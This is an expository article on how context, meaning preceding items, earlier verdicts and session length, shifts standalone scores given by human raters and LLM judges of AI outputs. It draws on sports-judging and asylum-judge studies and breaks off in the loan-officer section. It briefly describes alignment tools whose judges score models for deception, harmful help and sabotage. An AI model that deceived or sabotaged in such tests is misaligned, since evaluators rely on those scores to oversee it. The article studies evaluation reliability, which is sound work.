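# Context effects on standalone evaluations of AI behaviour

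## What a standalone judgment is and how its surroundings enter it

A standalone judgment is a score or verdict on one item against a scale or rubric, with no instruction to compare it with other items. The literature also calls it an absolute or pointwise judgment. People who evaluate AI systems often use these judgments. For example, a human rater marks a chatbot answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, or labels a reply to a dangerous request as harmful or not harmful. An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to score or classify outputs, does the same work in bulk.

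A standalone score can change with what the evaluator has just read, the verdicts the evaluator has just given, and how long the session has lasted, even though the score appears to describe only the output. A context effect is a change in the judgment of an unchanged item that comes from the other items, earlier verdicts, or the time at which the judgment is made.

Important assessments of AI models rely on standalone scores. Anthropic has used its testing toolbox Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model simulates scenarios that might lead the tested model to deceive or to help with harmful requests, and a judge model scores the transcripts. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool, has a judge score each test conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the tested model showed a given behaviour, such as sabotage,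 and reports the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

### One answer at a time, or two side by side

In a pairwise comparison, unlike a standalone judgment, the evaluator sees two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave LLM judges the same task in both forms. With one prompt, the judges scored a response from 1 to 7 on how well it followed formatting instructions. With the other, they chose which of two responses followed the instructions better.

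Position bias is the tendency of pairwise judges to favour whichever answer comes first or whichever comes second. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) describes it as by far the most discussed failure of LLM judges. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the usual treatment is to run each pair in both orders and combine the results. Standalone scoring has no second answer to favour, so *J1* (2025), a paper on training judge models, describes a pointwise (standalone) judge as position-consistent by design. This is true for one answer in one prompt, but not necessarily for a person with two hundred answers in a queue or a judge whose conversation still contains the last ten.

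Evaluators still have reasons to want standalone scores. Tripathi and colleagues tested four judge models on pairs of responses that followed the formatting instructions equally well. The models gave both responses the same score in 85–93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2–7% of pairwise comparisons. Rewriting the less-favoured answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of those that followed from absolute scores. However, standalone scores are coarser than comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), human annotators consistently preferred one of two responses in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same five-point helpfulness score.

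Coarse scales leave room for context, because a rater who has nothing to compare an answer with may find a comparison in its surroundings. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews a hiring experiment in which the presence of an alternative reversed which candidate received the higher salary offer. One imaginary programmer had written 70 programs in a special language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both offered the experienced candidate $33,200 and the one with high grades $31,200. People who saw only the experienced candidate offered $26,800, while those who saw only the one with high grades offered $32,700. Hardly anyone can tell whether 10 programs is a lot without another number to compare it with, but a grade average of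 4.9 out of 5 is easy to judge on its own.

Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum. They note that evaluation is purely separate only when a different person judges each option, since someone who judges options one after another may recall the previous one and compare. Most human scoring of AI outputs falls between these ends, because raters are asked about one answer at a time but remember others.

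### Separability

Standalone scoring assumes that the evaluator is separable, which Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, define as giving an item the same verdict whatever else the evaluator judges with it and wherever it stands in the sequence. In symbols, Y_i(c) = Y_i(c′) for every item i and every pair of contexts c and c′, where Y_i(c) is the score of item i in context c. They wrote the definition for batching, in which one prompt holds many items and the LLM judge returns a verdict on each, so their context consists of the item's slot (its place in the sequence), the membership of the set (which other items share the prompt) and the order of those others. For a person at a screen, the context also has to include the time already spent on the task.

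A weaker form of separability requires only that the decision stay the same. Separable scores guarantee separable decisions, but the reverse does not hold. For example, if 3 or more out of 5 counts as acceptable, a rater whose score for the same answer shifts between 4 and 5 with its surroundings has separable decisions but not separable scores.

Separability is a weak requirement. A rater who gives every answer a 3 meets it, and so does a harsh rater whose harshness is constant. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports aesthetic ratings on a five-point scale in which annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Differences that large matter when a project pools its raters, but they are lasting habits of particular people and need not involve context.

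The layout of the scoring form is also a separate matter. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave LLM judges a single text and varied only the order in which the prompt listed the possible scores. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first-listed option too often and Gemma-3-27B the last-listed one, and reordering the list changed the top-ranked candidate on 15–41% of prompts. This is a serious defect in a measuring instrument, but it does not breach separability if every item is scored on the same form, because the other items do not affect the score.

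A language model that receives each item in a fresh prompt is separable by construction, apart from numerical noise and randomness in text generation. People lack this guarantee because they cannot clear their memory between answers, and LLM judges lose it when someone puts several items into one prompt or conversation to save money.

### The ways in

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The chatbot gives a sensible number of days but doesn't mention that the rice should be refrigerated soon after cooking. A rater scores helpfulness from 1 to 5, with 3 as the pass mark. Seen alone, this answer is on the border between 2 and 3. Suppose the rater instead sees it fourth in each of two sessions, after three bad answers in one and three good answers in the other.

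The preceding items can affect a score directly. In a contrast effect, the score shifts away from them, so the rice answer scores higher after the bad ones and lower after the good ones. In assimilation, the score shifts towards them and the reverse happens. Both are serial effects, the general term for the influence of one item or verdict on the next judgment.

Earlier verdicts can also affect a judgment, regardless of the quality of the answers that received them. A rater who has just failed three answers in a row may feel that a pass is due and pass the rice answer. Another may fail it out of habit.

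The other answers in a session affect a rating by changing how the rater uses the scale. A rater has to decide what a 2 or a 4 looks like, and uses the answers in the session as examples. Hsee and colleagues illustrate this with test scores of 590 and 610, which should look further apart to someone who knows that scores run from 550 to 650 than to someone who knows that they run from 400 to 800. If everything else in the session is bad, the rice answer is near the top of the range the rater has seen, and a 3 or even a 4 seems fair.

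The effects of an item's position and of time on task don't depend on what the earlier items contained. An LLM judge may treat the first item in a prompt differently from the twentieth, and a person may do the same in a session. Over hours, a person's standard can drift, or change gradually. Fatigue makes a person less careful or accurate without necessarily changing their standard. For example, a tired rater might miss that the warning about cooling is absent.

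| Mechanism | Rice answer after three bad answers | Rice answer after three good answers | A further prediction that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast with the preceding items | Higher | Lower | Weakens if a middling answer comes in between |
| Assimilation to the preceding items | Lower | Higher | Weakens in the same way |
| Avoiding a streak of verdicts | Pass more likely | Fail more likely | Follows the verdicts even when the answers were all of middling quality |
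| Repeating earlier verdicts | Fail more likely | Pass more likely | Follows the verdicts in the same way |
| Scale setting by membership | Higher | Lower | The three answers can come anywhere earlier in the session |
| Slot | Same in both sessions | Same in both sessions | Score differs if the answer comes first |
| Fatigue | Same in both sessions | Same in both sessions | Errors increase late in a long session |

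Three of these mechanisms (contrast, streak avoidance and scale setting) predict the same thing for the rice answer. Higher scores after bad answers therefore show a context effect but not its cause. The explanations differ in the last column.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had twelve language models give yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. The most common verdict changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. But the earlier verdicts were accurate, so a history with many rejections of code also contained a lot of bad code. The main design therefore cannot separate the effect of the earlier verdicts from that of the items they judged.

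Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, come closer to isolating the effect of the other texts. Their judges rated the same answer from 1 to 5 with and without six other responses to the question in view, and had no earlier ratings to copy. The ratings still changed, in opposite directions for different judges. But the six responses made claims about the same question, so a judge could have treated them as evidence, whereas three unrelated answers in a rater's queue contain no such information about rice.

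### Scatter and shift

Some of the variation in scores has nothing to do with context. Gupta and colleagues had judge models score each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal. A difference in scores is evidence of a context effect only if it exceeds this run-to-run variation. Temkit's 15.3% probably includes some of this variation, because the models generated their verdicts with random sampling, and the most common verdict on a borderline item can change between two sets of ten runs.

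Context can add its own scatter to judgments. Suppose the items are shuffled in each of many sessions, and the rice answer passes in 80% of them. The decisions on it in two randomly chosen sessions then differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. For an item that passes with probability p, this probability is 2p(1 − p). The flip rate is the share of items whose decision differs between two conditions, and averaging 2p(1 − p) over all items gives the expected flip rate between two random contexts. Flips in opposite directions cancel in the totals, so the overall pass rate can stay the same while individual decisions change.

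A systematic shift is different in that repetition does not remove it. If the rice answer fails whenever a rater sees it alone but passes in 80% of mixed sessions, a majority vote over more mixed sessions only makes the pass more certain. (Whether the solitary verdict is the correct one is a further question.)

The same effect can appear as bias or as scatter, depending on how a project arranges its queue. Suppose raters give higher scores after seeing a bad answer, and the project always shows model A's output straight after the output of a weaker model B. Model A's score is then inflated on every item. If the queue is shuffled, all models benefit about equally often, and the effect becomes scatter. The first arrangement is worse because errors that correlate with the variable under study bias the conclusion however small the average error is, as Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026)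 explain in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*. They add that even 95% accuracy does not protect against this.

### Why small shifts matter near a cut-off

A half-point change matters little for an answer that any rater would score 1, but it decides whether the rice answer passes or fails. It also matters for a conversation that a Bloom judge could score 6 or 7, since only the 7 counts towards the reported rate.

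Xie and Alanwar quantify this with a threshold model derived for LLM judges that grade many items in one prompt. In the model, each item has an unobserved, continuous score in each context and passes when that score exceeds a cut-off. Scores are normally distributed across items and contexts. If context contributes a share D of their variance, the scores of one item in two independent contexts have correlation ρ = 1 − D.

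With the cut-off at the median, a short geometric argument gives the flip rate. Scale the scores to mean 0 and variance 1, and write the score in the second context as Z′ = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²)E, where Z is the score in the first context and E is an independent normal variable. Plotted in a plane, the points (Z, E) scatter evenly in all directions around the origin. Each of the two decisions splits the plane along a line through the origin, and the angle between the two lines is arccos ρ. The decisions disagree only in the two opposite wedges between the lines. Those wedges take up 2 arccos ρ out of a full turn of 2π, so

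flip rate = arccos(1 − D) / π.

If a context contributes 1% of the variance, then ρ = 0.99 and the angle is 0.1415 radians (about 8 degrees). Dividing the angle by π gives the share of decisions that the context flips, which is 4.5%. If the context contributes 10% of the variance, then ρ = 0.90, the angle is 0.451 radians (about 26 degrees), and the flip rate is 14.4%.

For small D the formula is close to √(2D)/π, so flips grow with the square root of the variance, and ten times the variance produces only about 3.2 times the flips. A context effect that looks negligible in an analysis of scores can therefore still change a noticeable number of decisions. Because variance is measured in squared units, a context that contributes 1% of the variance typically moves a score by a tenth of a standard deviation, and about 8% of all items lie within that distance of the median.

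The square root also makes flips hard to reduce by averaging. Averaging each item's scores over four independent contexts cuts the context's variance to a quarter, but the flip rate in the 10% case falls only from 14.4% to about 7.4%.

Moving the cut-off away from the median lowers the flip rate, multiplying it by roughly e^(−h²/2) when the cut-off is h standard deviations from the mean. But when the behaviour is rare, a larger share of flagged conversations lose their flag. If the cut-off is two standard deviations above the mean, evaluators flag 2.3% of conversations, and a context that contributes 1% of the variance flips only 0.6% of all decisions. Half of those flips remove a flag, which affects about 13% of flagged conversations, compared with 4.5% when the cut-off is at the median.

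The model assumes that context contributes the same variance to every item. Xie and Alanwar found small misfits that suggest some items are more sensitive than others. Temkit found that items on which an AI model gave mixed verdicts in fresh conversations shifted about twice as much as items on which it always gave the same verdict. That difference could arise without unequal sensitivity, because Temkit measured changes in yes-or-no answers, and the threshold model predicts larger changes near the cut-off even when context shifts every underlying score equally.

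## Contrast and assimilation between one item and the next

An exact definition of contrast and assimilation needs one item and two contexts. Suppose a rater scores item i either straight after a better item or straight after a worse one, with everything else unchanged. The shift is

Δ = Y_i(after better) − Y_i(after worse).

Assimilation makes Δ positive and contrast makes it negative.

A competition or an annotation queue shows each item in only one context, so researchers look instead for a link between each score and the one before it. The usual regression is

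Y_t = α + βY_(t−1) + controls + error,

where t is the place in the sequence. A positive β suggests assimilation and a negative β suggests contrast, but only if the quality of one item is unrelated to the quality of the item before it. Most disputes about sports scoring are about whether this condition holds.

The regression also cannot separate the influence of the preceding performance from that of its score. Kramer and Pustelnik separated the two in the laboratory in *Sequential effects in facial attractiveness judgments*. They isolated the effect of a preceding face by showing it without collecting a rating, and used another task to isolate the effect of a preceding response. In sport every performance gets a score, so a negative β could also come from judges who expect high and low scores to balance out.

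### Why similarity might decide the direction

The best-known explanation of why some comparisons produce assimilation and others contrast is the selective accessibility model, which the psychologist Thomas Mussweiler published in 2003. *Relativity in Social Cognition* (Unkelbach, Alves and colleagues, 2023), a review that Mussweiler co-wrote, describes its steps. A judge compares the item with a standard, such as the item just before it. The judge first forms a quick overall impression of whether the two are alike, based on obvious features such as category or extremity. If they seem alike, the judge looks for further similarities, and if they don't, the judge looks for differences. Either search mostly finds what the judge is looking for, and the score reflects what was found, so looking for similarities leads to assimilation and looking for differences leads to contrast.

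If the rice answer follows an excellent answer about storing chicken, a rater who looks for similarities may notice that both give a sensible number of days and score the rice answer generously. A rater who looks for differences may notice that only the chicken answer explains how to cool the food, and mark the rice answer down.

Experiments support the link between what judges look for and the direction of the shift. In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, Haar (2004) asked participants to act as teachers and grade two students' exams. He varied whether the first student performed well or badly, and used a seemingly unrelated task to focus participants on similarities or differences. Focusing on similarities made assimilation more likely, and focusing on differences made contrast more likely. Across three experiments, assimilation was stronger than contrast, which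 fits the model's assumption that people look for similarities by default.

Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, tested the idea in gymnastics, with students and experienced judges as participants. According to Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, they varied similarity either with a task of this kind or by giving two successive gymnasts the same or different nationalities. They found assimilation when similarity was high and contrast when it was low.

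In these experiments, the researchers controlled what the judges focused on. To predict whether contrast or assimilation would occur in a real competition or queue, we would need to know what judges look for when nobody prompts them.

### The 2004 Olympics and the order of starting

Damisch and colleagues also analysed gymnastics scores from the 2004 Olympics. Gymnasts scored higher when the gymnast just before them had scored well, and there was no sign of contrast. If the similarity account is right, judges see Olympic gymnasts as similar to one another.

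There is a simpler explanation. If weaker gymnasts start early and stronger ones late, each gymnast follows someone of similar ability, and neighbouring scores resemble each other even if the judges ignore the previous routine completely. Suppose each score is the sum of a gymnast's ability and the luck of the day. In a long field sorted by ability, neighbours have almost the same ability, so the correlation between their scores is close to

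var(ability) / (var(ability) + var(luck)).

If ability accounts for half the variance, unbiased judges will produce a correlation of about 0.5, which looks like strong assimilation.

Coaches have a reason to arrange such an order by saving their best gymnasts for last. Slate (2012) reported that the coach Bela Karolyi called it a mistake for the American team to have Jordyn Wieber compete first at the 2012 Olympics, because later performers usually get better scores.

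In *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics* (2020), the economist Kurt Rotthoff attributes the assimilation to the use of final rounds, in which the morning's lowest scorers traditionally start first. Joustra, Koning and Krumer (2021), in *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics*, point out that Rotthoff is wrong about modern finals on a single apparatus, where gymnasts draw lots for their starting positions. But they agree that the order in the 2004 data was not random, and note that Damisch and colleagues acknowledged this.

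Statistical controls for ability may not remove the problem. *Taste or Strategy?* (2026), a study of national bias in figure skating, examines an event whose second part has a seeded starting order. It concedes that skating quality may rise along that order in ways its controls do not capture.

Also, if coaches put gymnasts with equally hard routines next to each other, the gymnasts' scores will be similar for that reason alone. After the 2004 Games, the sport's governing body split the score in two. One panel now scores a routine's difficulty, and another scores its execution, starting from 10 and deducting for errors. Later researchers could therefore study only the execution scores, where judges have more discretion.

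### Gymnastics finals with a random order

Rotthoff (2015), in *(Not Finding a) Sequential Order Bias in Elite Level Gymnastics*, repeated the test with the new scores and found no influence of the preceding gymnast. The data came from the 2009 World Championships, which had no team competition. Rotthoff's 2020 paper reports the same result for the 2013 championships but does not print the estimates. Joustra and colleagues object that both analyses use the qualifying round, where coaches could still choose starting positions and where some gymnasts hold back because they expect to qualify anyway.

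Joustra and colleagues used only apparatus finals, from 18 European Championships, World Championships and Olympic Games between 2009 and 2017. To check the draw, they compared each gymnast's place in qualifying with their place in the starting order, and found an average rank correlation of 0.00 across 180 finals. Difficulty scores did not depend on the starting order either, so gymnasts do not seem to have changed their routines to suit their positions.

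The data cover 1,434 routines, of which 1,254 enter the test for an effect of the preceding gymnast. The coefficient on the previous execution score is −0.013, with a standard error of 0.028, and it is close to zero for men and women separately. Both scores are in standard deviations, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to +0.04. If the preceding gymnast does one standard deviation better, the next score changes by less than 0.06 points out of 10, even on the apparatus where scores vary most. (Women's scores did rise slightly over the course of a final, which is a separate effect.)

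In *Imperfections in a sport striving for perfection?*, a bachelor's thesis on women's gymnastics finals, Helder (2023) subtracted each gymnast's qualifying score from her score in the final. This removes lasting differences in ability and adjusts for competitions with stricter judges. Helder predicted assimilation but found no effect of the preceding gymnast.

Helder discusses another weakness of competitions as evidence about judges. A gymnast who has just watched a rival fall may become nervous and perform worse, so the next score could drop even if the judges assess her routine correctly. Chatbot answers collected in advance avoid this problem because they don't change with what the rater reads before them.

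The results from random finals suggest that the starting order produced the 2004 finding. They don't rule out the similarity account, because a coefficient near zero is an average over all pairs of neighbours. If judges assimilated gymnasts who seemed alike and contrasted those who seemed different, the two effects could cancel. A better test would estimate the effect separately for pairs that were close in qualifying and those that were far apart.

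### Synchronized diving

Kramer looked for the same effect in synchronized diving, where a computer draws the starting order. He collected all 3,872 scores from the eight finals at the 2012 and 2016 Olympics. Eight pairs compete in each final, women over five rounds and men over six, and eleven judges score each dive from 0 to 10.

With all rounds pooled, each judge's scores correlated positively with the same judge's preceding scores in all eight events, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.29. Divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and score lower on them, so high scores cluster early in the event and low scores cluster late. This clustering can produce a positive correlation that looks like assimilation. A rating project would create the same pattern if it sorted its queue from easy prompts to hard ones.

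Kramer then calculated the correlations within each round, and the sign reversed in six events. Their average correlations lay between −0.19 and −0.36, which suggests contrast. In the two women's events of 2016, the average was zero. Adjusting for the difficulty of the current dive changed little in the six events, but one of the two zero correlations became weakly positive, at 0.16.

Unbiased judges would also produce a negative correlation in this design, because a pair cannot follow itself. After the best pair in a round dives, for example, the next pair must be worse. The differences between n scores and their mean add up to zero, so if one score is d above the mean, the other n − 1 scores are on average d/(n − 1) below it. In a random order, the expected correlation between neighbouring scores is therefore −1/(n − 1), which is −1/7, or about −0.14, for eight pairs.

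Kramer compares the correlations with zero, but even without any bias they would average about −0.14 over the eight events, which is two-thirds of the observed average of −0.21. The remaining −0.07 is small compared with the differences between events, and a gap of that size would arise by chance roughly one time in five. Kramer's confidence intervals are much narrower than this suggests because Kramer treats the judges' correlations as independent evidence, although all eleven judges watched the same dives. The starting order also stays the same from round to round, so the study has only eight random orders.

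Joustra and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they standardize scores across all finals on an apparatus under the same rules, usually more than 60 routines, rather than within each final of eight.

A poor choice of controls can also bias a study that uses a random order. *The Behavior of Judges under the Gambler's Fallacy*, a master's thesis by Liu (2021), analysed synchronized swimming and hip hop dance competitions with random starting orders. Across 1,725 swimming scores, the coefficient on the judge's previous score ranged from −0.17 to +0.51 depending on the controls. One control was the judge's average over the previous three scores, which includes the score whose effect Liu wanted to measure. When that average is held fixed, a higher previous score implies a lower total for the two scores before it, so the coefficient no longer compares a good predecessor with a bad one.

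Liu's other test relates each change in a judge's scores to the two previous changes. The coefficients were consistently negative, which Liu takes as a sign that judges expect streaks to end. But independent scores would also give negative coefficients, of −2/3 and −1/3, because a score that is high by chance creates a rise followed by a fall. In five of six versions of the analysis, Liu's estimates for individual swimming judges are close to these values, with the first between −0.60 and −0.72 and the second between −0.26 and −0.38.

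| Study | Scores | Starting order | Link with the preceding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damisch and colleagues | Gymnastics, 2004 Olympics | Not random | Positive, but similar ability of neighbours could explain it |
| Rotthoff | Gymnastics, 2009 World Championships | Open to coaches' choices, according to Joustra and colleagues | None found |
| Joustra and colleagues | Gymnastics finals, 2009–2017 | Random | None found (−0.013, standard error 0.028) |
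| Helder | Women's gymnastics finals | Random | None found |
| Kramer | Synchronized diving, 2012 and 2016 Olympics | Random, one draw per event | Negative in six of eight events, though −0.14 is expected without bias |
| Liu | Synchronized swimming, 2019 | Random | Sign depends on the controls |

### Does similarity predict the direction?

Kramer's study shows how easily the similarity account can explain a result after the fact. He predicted assimilation because the divers in an event are the same sex and about the same age, wear similar clothes and perform many of the same dives. When he found contrast, he suggested that judging synchronization makes judges look for differences between partners, and that they carry this habit over when they compare a pair with the previous one.

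That explanation could be tested on the same data. Only five of the eleven judges score synchronization. The other six each score one diver's execution, so they have no reason to compare the partners. If the explanation is right, the contrast should be stronger among the five, but Kramer's analysis combines all eleven.

A rival idea is that brief impressions lead to assimilation and longer ones to contrast, but it doesn't explain the findings any better. Kramer notes that a dive lasts seconds and most gymnastics routines last far longer, yet the reported assimilation was in gymnastics.

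Unkelbach and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis that found mostly contrast and little assimilation in social comparisons. The meta-analysis did not account for how far the standard was from the person being judged, which, according to the theory, should determine whether contrast or assimilation occurs. But they acknowledge that nobody has defined in advance how far away a standard must be to count as extreme. If an experiment fails to produce contrast, researchers can therefore always say that the standard was too moderate.

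Barker and Imhoff (2021), whose experiments Unkelbach and colleagues describe, found a way to test the theory without such a definition. If x is the distance of the standard from the item and J the resulting shift in judgment, the theory implies a curve such as

J = ax − bx³, with a and b positive.

When x is near zero, the first term dominates and the judgment moves towards the standard. This shift is largest at x = √(a/3b), returns to zero at x = √(a/b) and becomes contrast beyond that point. The theory fails if the data do not have this shape, regardless of where the turning point lies.

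Participants judged a neutral computer-generated face shown next to one of 81 others, which ranged from four standard deviations below it to four above it on a trait. Extraversion judgements followed the predicted curve, with assimilation when the faces were within about one standard deviation of each other and contrast when they were further apart. Trustworthiness judgements also fitted the curve, but even the most extreme faces did not produce outright contrast. Dominance judgements showed no sign of assimilation. In later experiments, the researchers traced these differences to the wording of the questions. When they sampled questions from a longer list, both traits showed the predicted curve.

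This supports the theory, since the data could have contradicted it. But the shifts were less than about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the two faces were on the screen together, so the experiments did not test how one judgment affects the next. The curve also does not predict how the rating of the rice answer will shift after an answer that deserves a 1, because that depends on where the turning point lies for helpfulness ratings. If rewording a question can move the turning point, two rating guidelines could produce opposite shifts from the same queue.

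*Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2021) studied about 29,000 one-to-one interviews for study grants, in which candidates were assigned to evaluators and time slots almost at random. Candidates were rated lower when the evaluator's other candidates were better, and the quality of the previous candidate had the largest effect. This contrast effect was strongest when candidates had similar observable characteristics. The similarity account seems to predict the reverse, because similar candidates should lead evaluators to look for further similarities.

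A defender of the theory could reply that candidates with similar backgrounds may be more likely to remind an evaluator of each other and so prompt a comparison, while the gap in their quality decides whether that comparison produces assimilation or contrast. Barker and Imhoff's work gives this some support, since they report that people's tendency to compare two faces depended on whether the faces belonged to the same racial category. The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction. Similar backgrounds could now go with stronger assimilation or stronger contrast, and predicting which would require a measure of the quality gap, fixed before anyone looks at the scores.

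Studies of essay grading, the closest of these tasks to rating chatbot answers, have found both contrast and assimilation. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes an early experiment in which college students scored the same mediocre essays after either good or poor ones. They gave higher scores after the poor essays, and several other early experiments also found contrast. Most used inexperienced raters who scored only a few essays each. The paper's own analysis of essay ratings found assimilation. Training or practice might explain the difference, but so might the order of the essays, if those from one school or class reach a rater together. A project that wants to know which effect its own raters show has to shuffle the items and measure how scores change with the item before.

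## Expecting verdicts to balance out

Contrast changes how an item looks to the rater. Even without that change, a "yes" can become less likely after another "yes", because the rater expects verdicts to alternate or wants them to add up to a sensible total.

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a random sequence soon evens itself out, so that tails is "due" after a run of heads. It comes from expecting short sequences to resemble the whole population. A rater who thinks that half of all answers are acceptable, and has just passed three, may expect the rice answer to be bad before reading it.

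An implicit quota is the number of positive verdicts a rater feels a day or batch should contain, even though nobody has set such a number. *Daily Horizons* (Simonsohn and Gino, 2013) attributes these quotas to narrow bracketing, the habit of treating a small set of decisions as if it stood alone. A rater who expects to pass half of all answers then tries to pass half of today's. The paper suggests that the gambler's fallacy may be one cause. Another may be that raters fear looking too lenient or too harsh to a supervisor who checks a single day's work.

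### An urn that is too small

*Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) adapts a model by the economist Matthew Rabin. The decision-maker imagines that cases are drawn without replacement from an urn of N cases, a share α of which deserve a yes. Each yes therefore leaves fewer cases that deserve one, until the urn refills after every third case. In reality the cases are independent, as if the urn were infinitely large.

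Suppose N is 10 and α is one half. After one pass, 4 of the remaining 9 cases deserve a pass (44%), and after two passes, 3 of the remaining 8 do (37.5%). Suppose also that the rater doesn't know when the urn last refilled, and thinks the next case is equally likely to be the first, second or third draw since then. The rater then puts the probability of a good case at 44% after two passes, 48% after a fail then a pass, 52% after a pass then a fail, and 56% after two fails. The latest verdict counts for more because the earlier one is more likely to date from before the refill.

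The rater combines this expectation with the evidence in the case. If an answer's content is 20 times as likely to come from a good answer as from a bad one, a rater who starts at 37.5% ends at 92%, compared with 95% for a rater who starts at 50%. If the content is equally likely to come from either, the two stay at 37.5% and 50%. The fallacy should therefore matter mostly in borderline cases. Skill and effort can also reduce its effect on verdicts, even if the rater still holds the belief.

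People can also make the opposite mistake. In the hot-hand fallacy, someone who is unsure how good the cases are on average sees a streak and expects it to continue. In an early draft of *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014) looked for this in their data and found no strong evidence of it.

### Last verdict, last item or running total

The gambler's fallacy, contrast and quotas can all produce a no after a yes, but each ties the next verdict to something different. Let V be the last verdict, Q the quality of the last item and T the number of positive verdicts so far that day. In the regression

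Y_t = a + b₁V_(t−1) + b₂Q_(t−1) + b₃T_(t−1) + controls + error,

a simple gambler's fallacy makes b₁ negative, contrast makes b₂ negative and a daily quota makes b₃ negative. Good items tend to get a yes, and each yes raises the total, so a regression with only one of the three terms also picks up the effects of the others.

Even the full regression can mislead. If the researcher measures quality poorly, the previous verdict may be a better guide than the measurement to how good that item looked, and contrast will show up in b₁. If people react more strongly to verdicts they are sure of, the gambler's fallacy will make b₂ negative as well as b₁.

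The order of the last two verdicts provides another test. Under a quota, only the number of positive verdicts matters, whereas if evaluators contrast each item only with the previous one, the earlier verdict has no effect. The table shows the change in the chance of a yes, in percentage points, relative to two negative verdicts. The urn figures are changes in expectation, so only their ranking can be compared with the data.

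| | Both positive | Only the latest positive | Only the earlier positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn model, N = 10 | −12 | −8 | −4 |
| Contrast with the previous item only | Negative | Same as for both | 0 |
| Quota | Most negative | Negative | Same as for the latest |
| Asylum judges | −5.5 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| Loan officers | −7.5 | −3.2 | −6.9 |
| Loan officers with moderate approval rates | −16.5 | −8.3 | −9.6 |
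| Baseball umpires | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 |

The observed figures come from Chen and colleagues, who studied all three professions.

### Asylum judges

Each US immigration court assigns asylum cases to its judges at random, and the judges hear them in the order they arrive. The strength of one case should therefore have little relation to the strength of the next. A surge of refugees from a war would make consecutive cases more alike, which would hide alternation between grants and denials rather than create it.

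Across 150,357 decisions, 357 judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial, though the difference was only marginally significant. But some judges grant or deny almost every application from certain countries, so the order of cases can make little difference to their decisions. Without these extreme cases, the gap was 1.1 points, and it rose to 1.6 when both cases fell on the same day. It reached 3.3 points when the two applicants also had the same status, meaning that both had applied on their own initiative or both were seeking asylum as a defence against deportation. The 3.3-point figure is based on 16% of the decisions.

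A simple formula converts such a gap into reversed decisions. If judges grant a share a of cases and the coefficient on the last verdict is b, the grant rate is too high by −ba after a denial and too low by −b(1 − a) after a grant. Weighting each error by how often it arises gives

share reversed = −2ba(1 − a).

In the group with the 3.3-point gap, this comes to 1.6% of decisions. The data cannot show which decisions were wrong, because nobody knows the correct verdict in an asylum case.

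Within that group, the gap was about three times as large when both applicants had the same nationality. It was 4.8 points for judges with less than eight years' experience and 1.6 for the others, and it also shrank as individual judges gained experience. Judges who granted between 30% and 70% of comparable cases showed a gap of 6.8 points, while the rest showed none. The gambler's fallacy does not easily explain such a sharp divide, because if the strength of cases is normally distributed, a judge who grants a quarter of them has only about a fifth fewer cases close to the cut-off than one who grants half.

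A quota on recent grants is an unlikely cause. The regression compares decisions that follow the same number of grants among the judge's last five, so it measures the effect of a grant coming last rather than earlier, which a fixed total cannot explain. A daily quota is harder to exclude, because judges hear only about two asylum cases a day, so the previous verdict is almost the same as the day's total so far. But the alternation also appeared from one day to the next, at about half the strength.

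To test for contrast, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue predicted the strength of each case from the applicant's characteristics and added this measure to the regression. Their slides for *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2015) report that the previous verdict kept its effect, while a stronger previous case slightly raised the chance of a grant, which contrast should have lowered. However, the measure doesn't capture how convincing the testimony was. The evidence from the order of verdicts is also inconclusive, since the difference between −5.5 and −3.7 could easily be chance, and −0.8 is indistinguishable from zero. The asylum data show that judges react to the previous case, but not whether they react to its verdict or its strength. The 2014 draft called contrast unlikely, and the 2016 paper says that it remains possible.

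### Loan officers

The lending data come from an experiment that Cole, Kanz and Klapper ran in India. Professional loan officers reviewed six old applications per session, in random order, and approved or rejected each one. The experimenters knew which loans had performed well, so they could identify mistakes. They also randomly assigned one of three payment schemes:

- Flat: 20 rupees for every approval, whether the loan was good or bad.
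- Stronger: 20 rupees for approving a good loan, 10 for any rejection and nothing for approving a bad loan.
- Strongest: 50 rupees for approving a good loan and a loss of 100 for approving a bad one.

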